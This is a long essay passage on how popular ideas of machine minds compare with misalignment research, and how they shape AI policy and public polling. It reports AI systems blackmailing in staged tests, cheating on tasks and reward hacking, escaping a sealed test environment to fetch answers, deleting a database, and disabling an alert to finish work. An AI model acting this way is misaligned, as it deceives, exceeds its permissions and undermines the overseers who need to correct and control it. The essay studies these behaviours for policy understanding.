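*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a pattern of activity inside the model, called the "toxic persona", that became stronger in the misaligned versions. Strengthening it artificially made the normal GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. In ordinary text, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several related patterns were active on sarcasm and satire, which may be why the misaligned versions' answers often sound like a comic villain's. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment.

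These characters don't have to be machines. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activated similar patterns in four other models. They found fictional villains, but also accounts of abuse, political opinion pieces and sarcastic blog posts. Training models on these documents did not reliably make them malicious and often made them incoherent. Training them on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material did produce malicious answers, up to about 10% of the time. They suggest that the model may have already learned the villain character in pretraining, and that the question-and-answer format attached it to the assistant's role. But they can't show that the documents they found created the patterns.

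A fictional character's influence on an AI model may depend more on whether the character resembles an assistant than on whether it is an AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained on 6,000 stories about human characters, some helpful and some dismissive. The assistant picked up the characters' traits, more often when the characters resembled an assistant. If ordinary training works the same way, novels with rude receptionists could harm a chatbot's behaviour more than stories about hostile AIs like the Terminator.

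*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an alternative to the learned-character explanation, in which training on one feature also affects others that the model stores nearby. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI need stronger evidence before anyone bases regulation on them.

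### Does later training matter more?

Critics of AI 2027 warned that describing an AI takeover might help to cause one. AI Futures Project's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that post-training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and not like the Terminator. The group also expects companies to use a growing share of their computing power to reward models for solving hard problems, which could teach models to treat rules as obstacles. The o3 experiment, in which a model increasingly followed its grader as training went on, supports that concern.

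The reply also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment that trained Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats on its tasks. Claude cheated more afterwards, but post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect. The group adds that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". If the problem proves serious, it says, companies should filter their training data instead of asking everyone to stop writing about AI. It also argues that good stories should improve AI if bad ones can make it worse.

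The results from Tice and colleagues support the last point, although their documents about well-behaved AI did not protect against emergent misalignment. Claude 4 is an awkward example for the group because Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail. Its post-training covered ordinary chats, where it behaved like an assistant, but not the staged crisis in which it behaved like a fictional AI. A reader had already raised this objection in a comment on the reply, suggesting that a model falls back on characters from pretraining in situations far outside its later training.

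Broader post-training leaves fewer such situations, but developers can't foresee them all. What a model learned in pretraining could therefore matter most in rare emergencies, where mistakes may also do the most harm. Good stories also can't replace well-designed rewards. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if training rewarded cheating. Marks and his co-authors are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its character explains, and whether much longer post-training will make their account less accurate.

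### What the evil machine gets right

Someone who expects AI to behave like a film villain can now point to models that have done so. The model trained on insecure code even counts as malicious by the test suggested for the office agent, because it recommended poison when it had nothing to gain. But the folk model of a machine that wakes up and resents people leads to wrong predictions. The behaviour disappeared after further training on 120 examples of secure code, which would be unlikely if the model held a real grudge. The model had learned to produce what a malicious character would say, and its developers could change the character by changing the training.

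Marks and colleagues warn that a model might portray its assistant as resentful of being mistreated by people, and that the assistant might then sabotage its developer in revenge. They think this could happen whether or not the system feels anything, which is one reason they recommend treating the assistant as if its interests mattered. They have not observed this behaviour so far.

There is better evidence that a model's representations of emotions affect what it does. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identifies patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. In a test where the model could threaten to reveal an affair, an early version chose blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. A moderate increase in "anger" also led to more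 blackmail, but with a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat.

The research shows that "desperate" can be a useful description of a model, because the word refers to a pattern that engineers can measure and that changes what the model does next. It does not show that Claude feels desperate or angry. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, strengthening the pattern made the model cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A reader could easily have taken that reasoning for the work of a cold, efficient machine.

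## How ideas about machine minds enter policymaking

Politicians watch the same films as everyone else, and very few of them have trained an AI system. Their ideas about machine minds could distort policy in three ways. Politicians could choose the wrong measures, for example by regulating humanoid robots and ignoring the software that processes insurance claims, or by relying on a single off switch to stop any machine that misbehaves. They could see no need for rules until a machine becomes conscious. Or they could dismiss a real danger because it sounds like the plot of a film.

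All three are plausible, but the public record contains better evidence of the third than of the other two.

### Two presidents at Camp David

The best-documented case of a film influencing technology policy concerns computer security. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructs it from interviews and documents in the Reagan Library. On 4 June 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks, he described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

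Reagan's question led to 15 months of memos and studies, and in September 1984 he signed a directive on computer security, NSDD-145.

Vessey could answer quickly because specialists had worried about the problem for years. Kaplan's *Dark Territory* describes how Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warned in 1967 that a skilled intruder could break into a computer network and roam through it. The warning annoyed the chief scientist of the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, who compared a security requirement to telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles. In 1980 the *WarGames* screenwriters visited Ware because they doubted that a hacker could reach a military computer by telephone. Ware told them it was possible, since some officers left a line open to work from home at weekends.

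Reagan therefore learned from a film what an expert had been saying for 16 years. The film brought the problem to his attention, but people who already knew the subject worked out the response. The directive's main author, Donald Latham, had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA) and knew that it was breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), names foreign nations, terrorists and criminals as threats. It also orders officials to continue work begun under an earlier directive.

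*WarGames* shows a second danger besides the teenager's hacking. The military has given a computer control of its missiles, and the computer keeps trying to win a war it treats as a game. This is much closer to misalignment, but the published text of the directive covers only hostile outsiders. Officials acted on the part of the film that matched a danger they already knew about.

The directive made the NSA responsible for securing private computers as well as the government's. Representative Jack Brooks, a defender of civil liberties, soon got Congress to pass a law that overrode it.

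The story about President Joe Biden is much weaker. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signing new AI order* that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David before he signed an executive order on AI. The film's villain is a sentient rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with Biden and said that if the president had not already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

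But Biden was already concerned about AI. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings with scientists, executives and civil society groups, in which he saw fake images of himself and his dog and heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He made labeling AI-generated content a priority and wanted to protect older people from phone scammers who imitate relatives' voices. Both aims respond to misuse and can be explained without the Entity. The order also required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, which is useful against misalignment too.

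The anecdote grew quickly. Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the film had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. That November the American Family Association, a conservative Christian group, ran the headline *Biden's AI policy is based on a movie* (2023). The article quoted a critic named Denton, who complained more broadly that most leaders take their ideas of AI from science fiction and so miss the real threats. Denton thought killer robots "really could be a thing" but were not the most important threat. Nobody has shown that the order would have been different if Biden had not seen the film.

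### Campaigners who avoided the Terminator

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons and attended their events. She found that fiction had not led them to the issue, but that they used it to make conversation easier between groups. Films would seem most likely to set the agenda in this campaign, because it calls the weapons "killer robots". Carpenter's survey found that this name made little difference to public opinion.

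*The SkyNet factor* (2014), an article on the political science website Good Authority, describes how campaigners came to seek a ban on autonomous weapons for reasons that don't depend on what a machine thinks or feels. The roboticist Noel Sharkey doubted that a robot could tell soldiers from civilians, as the laws of war require. Article 36, the first organisation to call for a ban, saw a similar problem in existing weapons that go off when somebody comes near.

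When worried scientists first asked disarmament groups for help, the groups turned them down because of the hype around autonomous weapons. They feared that people would treat the issue as science fiction. They did not launch a joint campaign until April 2013, six years after scientists first raised the alarm. The groups may have had other reasons to wait, but this is the clearest case of the third distortion, and it affected people who did not want to dismiss the danger.

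Once their campaign had started, disarmament campaigners decided to mention science fiction films first. Marc Garlasco, an experienced campaigner, cited a character in *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". He recommended getting science fiction out of the way before talking about real weapons. The campaign's first press release said that it was not about the Terminator, and its mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Campaigners spoke to governments about "meaningful human control".

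Delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in May 2014. According to Good Authority, no campaigner mentioned the Terminator or Robocop on the floor. Defenders of the weapons were the ones who brought up science fiction, because they wanted to portray the campaign against them as hype. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective".

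Campaigners have a reason to deny that films influenced them, and people don't always know where their ideas came from, so Carpenter's observations are better evidence of what campaigners said in public than of why they first became worried. Still, Carpenter points out in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) that American fiction has many kinds of armed robot, not all of them rebels. She suspects that the robot uprising became the popular image because people were already uneasy about machines deciding whom to kill.

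Military officials also borrow from films. Reynolds (2023) writes that the US defence bureaucracy uses popular culture to explain the stakes and risks of military AI. A film reference is therefore poor evidence that the speaker wants a ban or got their opinion from the film.

The campaign continued despite being compared to a film. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reported that ministers and UN officials had called on states to begin negotiating a treaty. Such a treaty would cover weapons that work as their commanders want, but would not address misaligned agents in other settings, such as an insurance office.

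### What gets a legislator's attention

Even if films don't set the agenda, politicians might respond more to a good story than to facts. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested this with a leading AI think tank by emailing more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received a webinar invitation with one of six messages, which told a story, gave expert information or only described the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about US-China rivalry, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition software.

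Schiff and Schiff counted how many offices clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the plain description, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, which they treat as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the plain description, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. Ethical messages worked as well as economic ones. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more, and so did those in more professional legislatures.

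In an article about the experiment, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Schiff and Schiff say that narratives can be "just as persuasive" as expert information. Their measurements don't establish this, because a click shows only that someone in the office was interested. A legislator who thinks AI is harmless may click on a story about a wrongful arrest without changing his mind.

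The example stories also did not include a machine with a mind of its own, so nobody knows whether a story about a robot revolt would have interested legislators or led them to delete the email. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT came out, and by now most offices have probably received many emails about AI.

American policymakers seem to have heard less about machine minds than about other AI issues. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, identifies three especially prominent ways of presenting AI to them: as an economic, geopolitical or ethical issue. A legislator who hears about jobs, China and biased software may never need to form a view on how a machine would respond if someone tried to stop it.

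### Rivers, weather and artificial persons

Several American states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Their wording suggests that legislators were more concerned with legal rights for nature than with machines becoming conscious. Idaho's 2022 law lists AI together with nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's 2024 law adds plants, bodies of water, astronomical objects and the weather. Environmental campaigners had been seeking legal rights for rivers and lakes, with some success, and a list like this stops courts and local governments from granting them.

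Legal personhood doesn't require a mind, since companies have it. Legislators can also withhold it from AI for a reason unrelated to consciousness. If an AI system could be held legally responsible for an accident, the company behind it might leave the victim to sue a program with no money.

House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid them to marry, own property or serve as company officers. It would also leave people and companies responsible for the harm that AI does. The declaration is a claim about machine minds, which a legislature can't settle by voting, and the rule on responsibility would work just as well if that claim were wrong.

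None of these laws postpones safety rules until a machine is conscious. A legislator could still make that mistake by taking a declaration that AI is nonsentient as reassurance that it is safe, when an agent that the state of Ohio has declared nonsentient can still switch off an alert.

### A switch with more than one setting

Proposals for a mandatory off switch are more relevant to misalignment. California's legislature passed one in 2024 as part of Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to consider whether a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. This limit is sensible but leaves a large gap, since a developer can't switch off a model that other people have downloaded.

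The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, has a name that suggests a single off switch. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and describes it in *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026). The bill would require AI companies to maintain the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order restrictions on a model that posed a catastrophic risk, but could order a shutdown only if nothing less would work.

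Lieu's main reasons for the requirement don't depend on a folk model of AI. He compares it to the emergency switches on factories, subways and jet skis, and to recalls of contaminated food. He also cites an episode from June 2026, when the Commerce Department thought the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models were too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. The department had to use an export control directive, and Anthropic took the models offline. Lieu argues that officials should not have to improvise in an emergency, and this argument applies whether or not people think the machine has a mind.

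A shutdown switch is still only part of the solution, because a system may interfere with it, as the office agent did with its alert, and because shutting a model down leaves its training unchanged. Legislators would be wrong to think a switch made other safety work unnecessary, but they can support the bill without believing that.

Lieu's description of AI agents is less reliable than his case for the switch. He writes that if he gave his son $4 for milk that now costs $5, the boy would come home without milk rather than rob a bank. Lieu thinks an AI agent lacks this common sense because it is "obsessively locked onto its goal". He then quotes an agent that deleted a software company's database and, when asked why, replied that it had "violated every principle I was given". An agent that can list the rules it broke may understand them. It may have invented its explanation afterwards, but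 the explanation is at least as consistent with a model that knows what people want and doesn't act on it as with a literal-minded machine.

### What politicians said in 2026

Lieu's article begins with an incident at OpenAI. The company gave its most advanced model a cybersecurity test in a sealed environment without internet access. By his account, the model broke out and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers. Lieu insists that the model was not malicious and was "just trying to finish its homework", which he says should scare people more, not less. Within a few paragraphs, he moves from this example of misalignment to misuse, asking what would happen if a person gave such a model bad intentions.

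Campaigners for his bill are less careful with these distinctions. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* presents two incidents as signs that AI is slipping out of human control: the break-in at Hugging Face, and an authorised security test in which an Anthropic model broke into nearly all of an agency's classified systems. The model in the test was under control, because its testers had asked it to break in. The test is evidence about misuse, and it is alarming because of what a hostile user could do with the same model.

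Senator Bernie Sanders argued in September for a pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes him defining superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", which could operate independently and beyond people's control. He based his call on warnings from AI company leaders and said a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future.

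The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a more detailed account on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that he wants other countries to agree to:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
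- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first of these is close to a definition of alignment, and the last includes misuse. The committee member who raised the subject had made a similar division. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) asks about cyber-criminals and hostile states, and then about companies that use AI to improve AI with no people involved. Burnham also discussed a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had probably made possible.

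| Speaker | Malice by the machine | Misuse by people | Misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Lieu, August | Ruled out | Someone may give a model bad intentions | A model broke out of a test to find the answers |
| Bernie Sanders, September | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Superintelligence may escape human control |
| Liam Byrne, November | Not mentioned | Criminals and hostile states may use AI | AI may improve AI with no people involved |
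| Andy Burnham, November | Not mentioned | Bad actors may get hold of AI | AI may improve itself in ways people can't control |

All four politicians want more control over AI, so they may not be typical. But they don't fit the picture of leaders who fear an angry robot. Musheno remarked that policymakers know less about misalignment than about misuse, yet these four give misalignment more attention than that would suggest.

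"Loss of control" is vaguer than misalignment, however, because it names an outcome without explaining why it would happen. Listeners who hear only that a superintelligent mind may escape control can fill in their own reason, and some will assume the machine is resentful. Lieu's homework comparison leaves less room for such guesses. So does a letter to Burnham from the government's AI Security Institute, which says there are "no known methods" for making sure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

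That letter also bears on the question of triggers. Burnham's tipping point comes when AI can improve itself without human direction, and Sanders wants to prevent AI that is smarter than any human. Both thresholds concern ability and don't require a machine to be conscious. But any threshold can make the time before it seem safe. The institute was describing models that exist now, and the office agent would be far below both thresholds.

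Science fiction does come up in these debates, usually as a comparison the speaker has to overcome. In a 2026 Senate speech recorded by GovInfo, a senator said knowledgeable people feared that "what was once seen as science fiction" could soon become real. Like the weapons campaigners, the senator seems to have expected the comparison and addressed it in advance.

Critics who think politicians focus on the wrong AI danger disagree about which danger matters most. Crawford (2025), in *Science Fiction Won't Kill You, but the Terms of Service Will*, argues that the true danger is corporate systems that quietly change how people behave, rather than killer robots. She also finds support for this in fiction, including *Black Mirror* and *Her*. A legislator who took her advice would stop worrying about robots but still might not think about misalignment.

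### Do films explain the calls for a moratorium?

Some opponents of regulation argue that fear of AI comes largely from films and television, which for decades have shown computers and robots that rebel or malfunction and kill people. On this view, proposals to pause development, or to make companies get a licence for advanced AI, address an imaginary problem. These opponents also warn that a temporary moratorium might be hard to lift, because people tend to stick with existing arrangements, and that licences could slow innovation and protect large companies from competitors. They conclude that policymakers should correct for the influence of science fiction before they decide anything.

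The claim about audiences is the weakest part. Experiments have found that pictures of film villains do little by themselves to reduce support for AI, and the people who watch the most science fiction are not reliably more hostile to AI. The politicians calling for limits in 2026 also gave other reasons, including a break-in, a letter from a government institute and warnings from the companies themselves. Films may have made politicians such as Lieu more willing to believe these things, but anyone can check independently whether the model broke out of its test.

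A fear that comes from a film may still be justified. Reagan got his worry about hackers from *WarGames*, and he was right to worry, although some lawmakers were trying not to smile when he brought it up.

The origin of a belief matters when nothing else supports it. If a voter fears AI only because of *The Terminator*, that fear is not evidence of danger, and neither is the fear of a million others who got it from the same film. This is a good reason to give little weight to the number of people who are afraid, but not to reject a proposal that some of them support.

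A stronger argument is that a moratorium could be hard to lift, whether people adopted it because of a film or because of a safety test. Its supporters should therefore say what would end it. But if companies and governments come to depend on AI systems before the law requires that someone be able to switch them off, a later legislature may find it just as hard to introduce that requirement.

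## What opinion polls show people fear

Most Americans agree with politicians who want more control over AI. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and President Donald Trump dismissed their warnings. At least four national polls on AI then came out within a month. They clearly show that Americans are worried, but they show much less about what people think a dangerous AI system would do.

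### Four polls in one month

Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September for the news outlet Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Nearly half (48%) thought AI was already good enough and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue. About half believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% attributed the warnings to marketing.

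CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were also hopeful about scientific advances and wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. AP-NORC's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), highlights that eight in ten adults consider keeping AI under human control and protecting American workers to be priorities for the government.

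Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, is the most informative poll on what kind of danger people have in mind. It found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Asked which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity, even though the news that month was full of warnings about rogue agents.

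### How one fear can score 73% or 16%

Earlier polls had produced much lower figures. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026, 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 voters between 29 May and 3 June, and about 25% thought extinction from AI was likely. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list, and only 16% picked "Robots / artificial intelligence".

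| What the pollsters measured | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |
| Belief in at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% |
| Concern that AI will end the human race | March–April 2026 | 45% |
| Belief that extinction from AI is likely | May–June 2026 | About 25% |
| AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | August 2025 | 16% |

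Some of the spread may reflect real changes in opinion over those 13 months, but much of it probably comes from differences in the questions. Something with a tiny chance of threatening human survival is still a potential threat, so a person who puts that chance at 1% can honestly tell the Quinnipiac University Poll that they are concerned. YouGov asked about a more specific outcome, the end of the human race, and a threat to survival may not go that far.

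The answer options matter too. In the spring YouGov survey, 18% said they were not sure, while about 2% gave no answer in the Quinnipiac poll. Among people who took a side, about 54% were concerned in the YouGov survey and 74% in the Quinnipiac poll, which narrows the gap from 28 points to 20. The wording, the polling method or six months of alarming news could account for the rest.

Both pollsters asked about a danger that respondents might never have considered. One reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, argues that YouGov's "how concerned, if at all" wording probably biases the answers. It is awkward to tell an interviewer that human extinction doesn't concern you.

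In a second YouGov survey from March 2026, 41% were concerned about the possibility that any technology would end the human race. This figure should be clearly higher than the 45% for AI alone, since it covers AI as well as other technologies such as nuclear weapons. The difference is small enough to be chance, but people seem to find it easier to worry about one named machine than about a category that includes it.

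People can also worry about something they think unlikely, as a homeowner can about fire, because it would be so bad if it happened. In an earlier poll on nine threats to humanity, YouGov found that the threats ranked somewhat differently by likelihood than by concern. Forty-four percent of respondents thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, far fewer than thought so of nuclear weapons (70%) or world war (67%).

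### Choosing between dangers

When people have to pick from a list, the share who pick AI depends on what else is on it. In an August 2025 survey, the other options included nuclear war, which 55% of people picked, climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Only 12% of Democrats picked AI, compared with 18% of Republicans. Republicans weren't necessarily more worried about AI, since 56% of Democrats had used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans. When YouGov asked about AI alone the following spring, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned.

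The same effect explains an apparent contradiction from 2023. In that year's AIMS survey, nearly half of Americans thought extinction from AI likely, yet when Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause, few named AI. A person can think AI might well cause human extinction and still think nuclear war is more likely to. The higher figure from 2025, 16%, isn't evidence of a trend, because people could choose three causes that year and only one in 2023.

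Quinnipiac made respondents choose between misuse and autonomous agents. Although 33% chose autonomous agents, more people than that worry about them, as the majority in the CBS News poll shows. Someone may fear both dangers but find criminals slightly more frightening. The forced choice is therefore good evidence of which danger people rank first, but not of how many take the other one seriously.

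More people are very concerned about familiar risks of AI than about extinction. In the spring survey, YouGov found that 63% of people were very concerned about deepfakes (fabricated video and audio), 57% about a decline in human oversight of decisions, 45% about job losses, and 18% about the end of the human race. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern about AI has kept rising among young adults, who expect it to take jobs. But young people in the YouGov survey were about as likely to be concerned about extinction as the oldest respondents, at 43% of those under 30 and 44% of those aged 65 and over.

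AI ranks low when voters are asked about political issues in general. In the poll by The Argument, only 6% named it as one of their top two. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for the magazine, worried that it might take a crisis to change that. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post sees the same pattern in climate politics, where over half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed but Europe's green parties did not surge.

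### Why worry rose among liberals and not conservatives

YouGov has asked Americans about AI ending humanity since 2023, and its results can be used to test some explanations of the fear. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned.

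Folk models can't easily explain this change. Liberals and conservatives grew up with the same films and began at almost the same level of concern. Any beliefs that both groups had absorbed from HAL and the Terminator by 2023 can't by themselves explain why only one group changed. Overall concern has also changed too quickly for a slow cultural influence to be the cause. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% of adults were concerned about AI ending the human race in late 2024, compared with 45% in YouGov's survey 16 months later.

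Unfamiliarity is not the main source of people's fear of AI. If people feared AI because they knew it only from stories, those who use it should be calmer. In YouGov's earlier poll on threats to humanity, they were more worried. 37% of people who never used AI tools were concerned, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. This doesn't prove that using AI frightens anyone, since worried people may follow AI more closely and therefore try it more.

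News may better explain the rise in worry. Between 2023 and 2026, models broke out of tests, and the people who built them began asking for a slowdown. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of such warnings, suggests that worry also grew in Britain, which American party politics can't directly explain. But conservatives heard about the same events as liberals, so news alone should have raised concern in both groups, unless they followed very different news or believed different parts of it.

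Political cues could explain the difference. Trump treats AI as an economic priority and has pushed back against a slowdown, which gives his supporters a reason to discount the warnings and his opponents a reason to believe them. The National AI Opinion Monitor, described in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, found a similar split in confidence in AI. Between late 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, and August 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The change of president may partly explain both shifts.

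Cues from political leaders have limited influence, though. In the Politico poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters, and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause, disagreeing with the president they voted for. Party loyalty is also weak on this issue. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans think their own party is better equipped to handle AI.

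The size of the party gap also depends on the question. In late September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. But Clearer Thinking, which measured 16 concerns about AI, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. Conservatives were only slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Because the overall measure combines all 16 concerns, it could hide a political split over one of them.

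The most likely explanation is that reports of misbehaving models gave everyone a reason to worry, and politics affected who became more worried. Conservative concern may have stayed level because the news raised it while politics lowered it, though two poll results three years apart can't confirm that. The group of people who call themselves liberal may also have changed. Folk models may still shape what people imagine when they hear that a model has escaped from a test, but they don't explain the rise in concern.

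### Experts and the public

Polls usually cover only the public. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, 1,110 lay people and 119 academic AI experts rated 71 short scenarios about AI, on subjects such as health care, art and war. The experts thought the scenarios were more likely to come true, less risky and more useful than the public did. When judging a scenario overall, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much.

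Slovic found a similar gap between experts and the public over nuclear power. The gap doesn't show that the public is wrong. People who work on a technology may be too fond of it, and the loudest warnings about AI in September 2026 came from people who run AI companies.

The comparison is also narrower than a study of the two groups' theories would be, because the researchers collected ratings, as Slovic did, rather than explanations, as Kempton did. An engineer and a lorry driver who gave a scenario about AI in warfare the same risk score would appear to agree, even if they pictured quite different failures.

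### What "very concerned" leaves out

Polls on extinction can also record different fears as the same answer. Three people might all say they are very concerned, but one imagines a machine that comes to hate its makers (malice), another a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus (misuse), and the third a system that pursues a badly chosen goal and disables whatever gets in its way (misalignment).

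Quinnipiac's forced choice separates out misuse, but its option "autonomous AI agents doing harm" still covers hateful machines, misaligned ones and ones that simply malfunction. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) is somewhat more specific about the cause of harm. It reports that 69.5% of Americans expect harmful outcomes that nobody intended. This probably excludes terrorism, but it could include bugs or job losses as easily as misalignment.

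The same survey shows how hard it is to infer a folk model from an answer about trust. Fewer than 30% of people thought generative AI could operate in the public's best interest, and the university's researchers take this as a sign that Americans think AI has limited agency. But people could also give that answer because they think AI has plenty of agency and uses it for its own ends.

The demand for human control of AI is ambiguous. The eight in ten who want it may have different things in mind, from keeping the ability to shut down a rogue system to having a person approve a mortgage. Rutgers University reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

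Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. He added that he didn't know where AI would end up. A pollster with only his questionnaire answers might count him as worried about jobs, extinction or both, but wouldn't know whether he expected robots to act out of anger.

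In its spring survey, YouGov also asked whether AI systems would eventually become conscious, and 40% said they already were or definitely or probably would be. Comparing those people's fear of extinction with everyone else's would show whether the two are related. Pollsters could also investigate more directly by describing an agent that switches off an alert to finish its work, then asking people why they think it did so and what should happen next.

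## Which descriptions of the risk survey experiments support

Polls record what people already fear, while experiments can show how different descriptions of a danger change their answers. The best description of AI risk for campaigners and journalists to use depends on whether they want to make people more worried, win support for a policy, or help people understand the danger.

A text can easily worry readers, win their support for a policy, or help them understand an AI system without doing the other two. If a newspaper reports that an insurance office's AI agent "turned on its supervisors", readers may be alarmed but wrong about what happened. A petition demanding that a person approve every claim may attract people who have no view about AI and are just tired of automated phone lines. A careful account of how training rewarded the agent for finishing tasks may help readers predict what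 it will do next without worrying them more.

Better understanding can also make some people more worried and others less. Someone who thought a machine without feelings must be harmless should become more worried after learning why the agent disabled its alert, while someone who expected machines to wake up and take revenge may be relieved. If the two groups are the same size, average concern may not change, even though everyone has learned something.

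### Jobs first, extinction last

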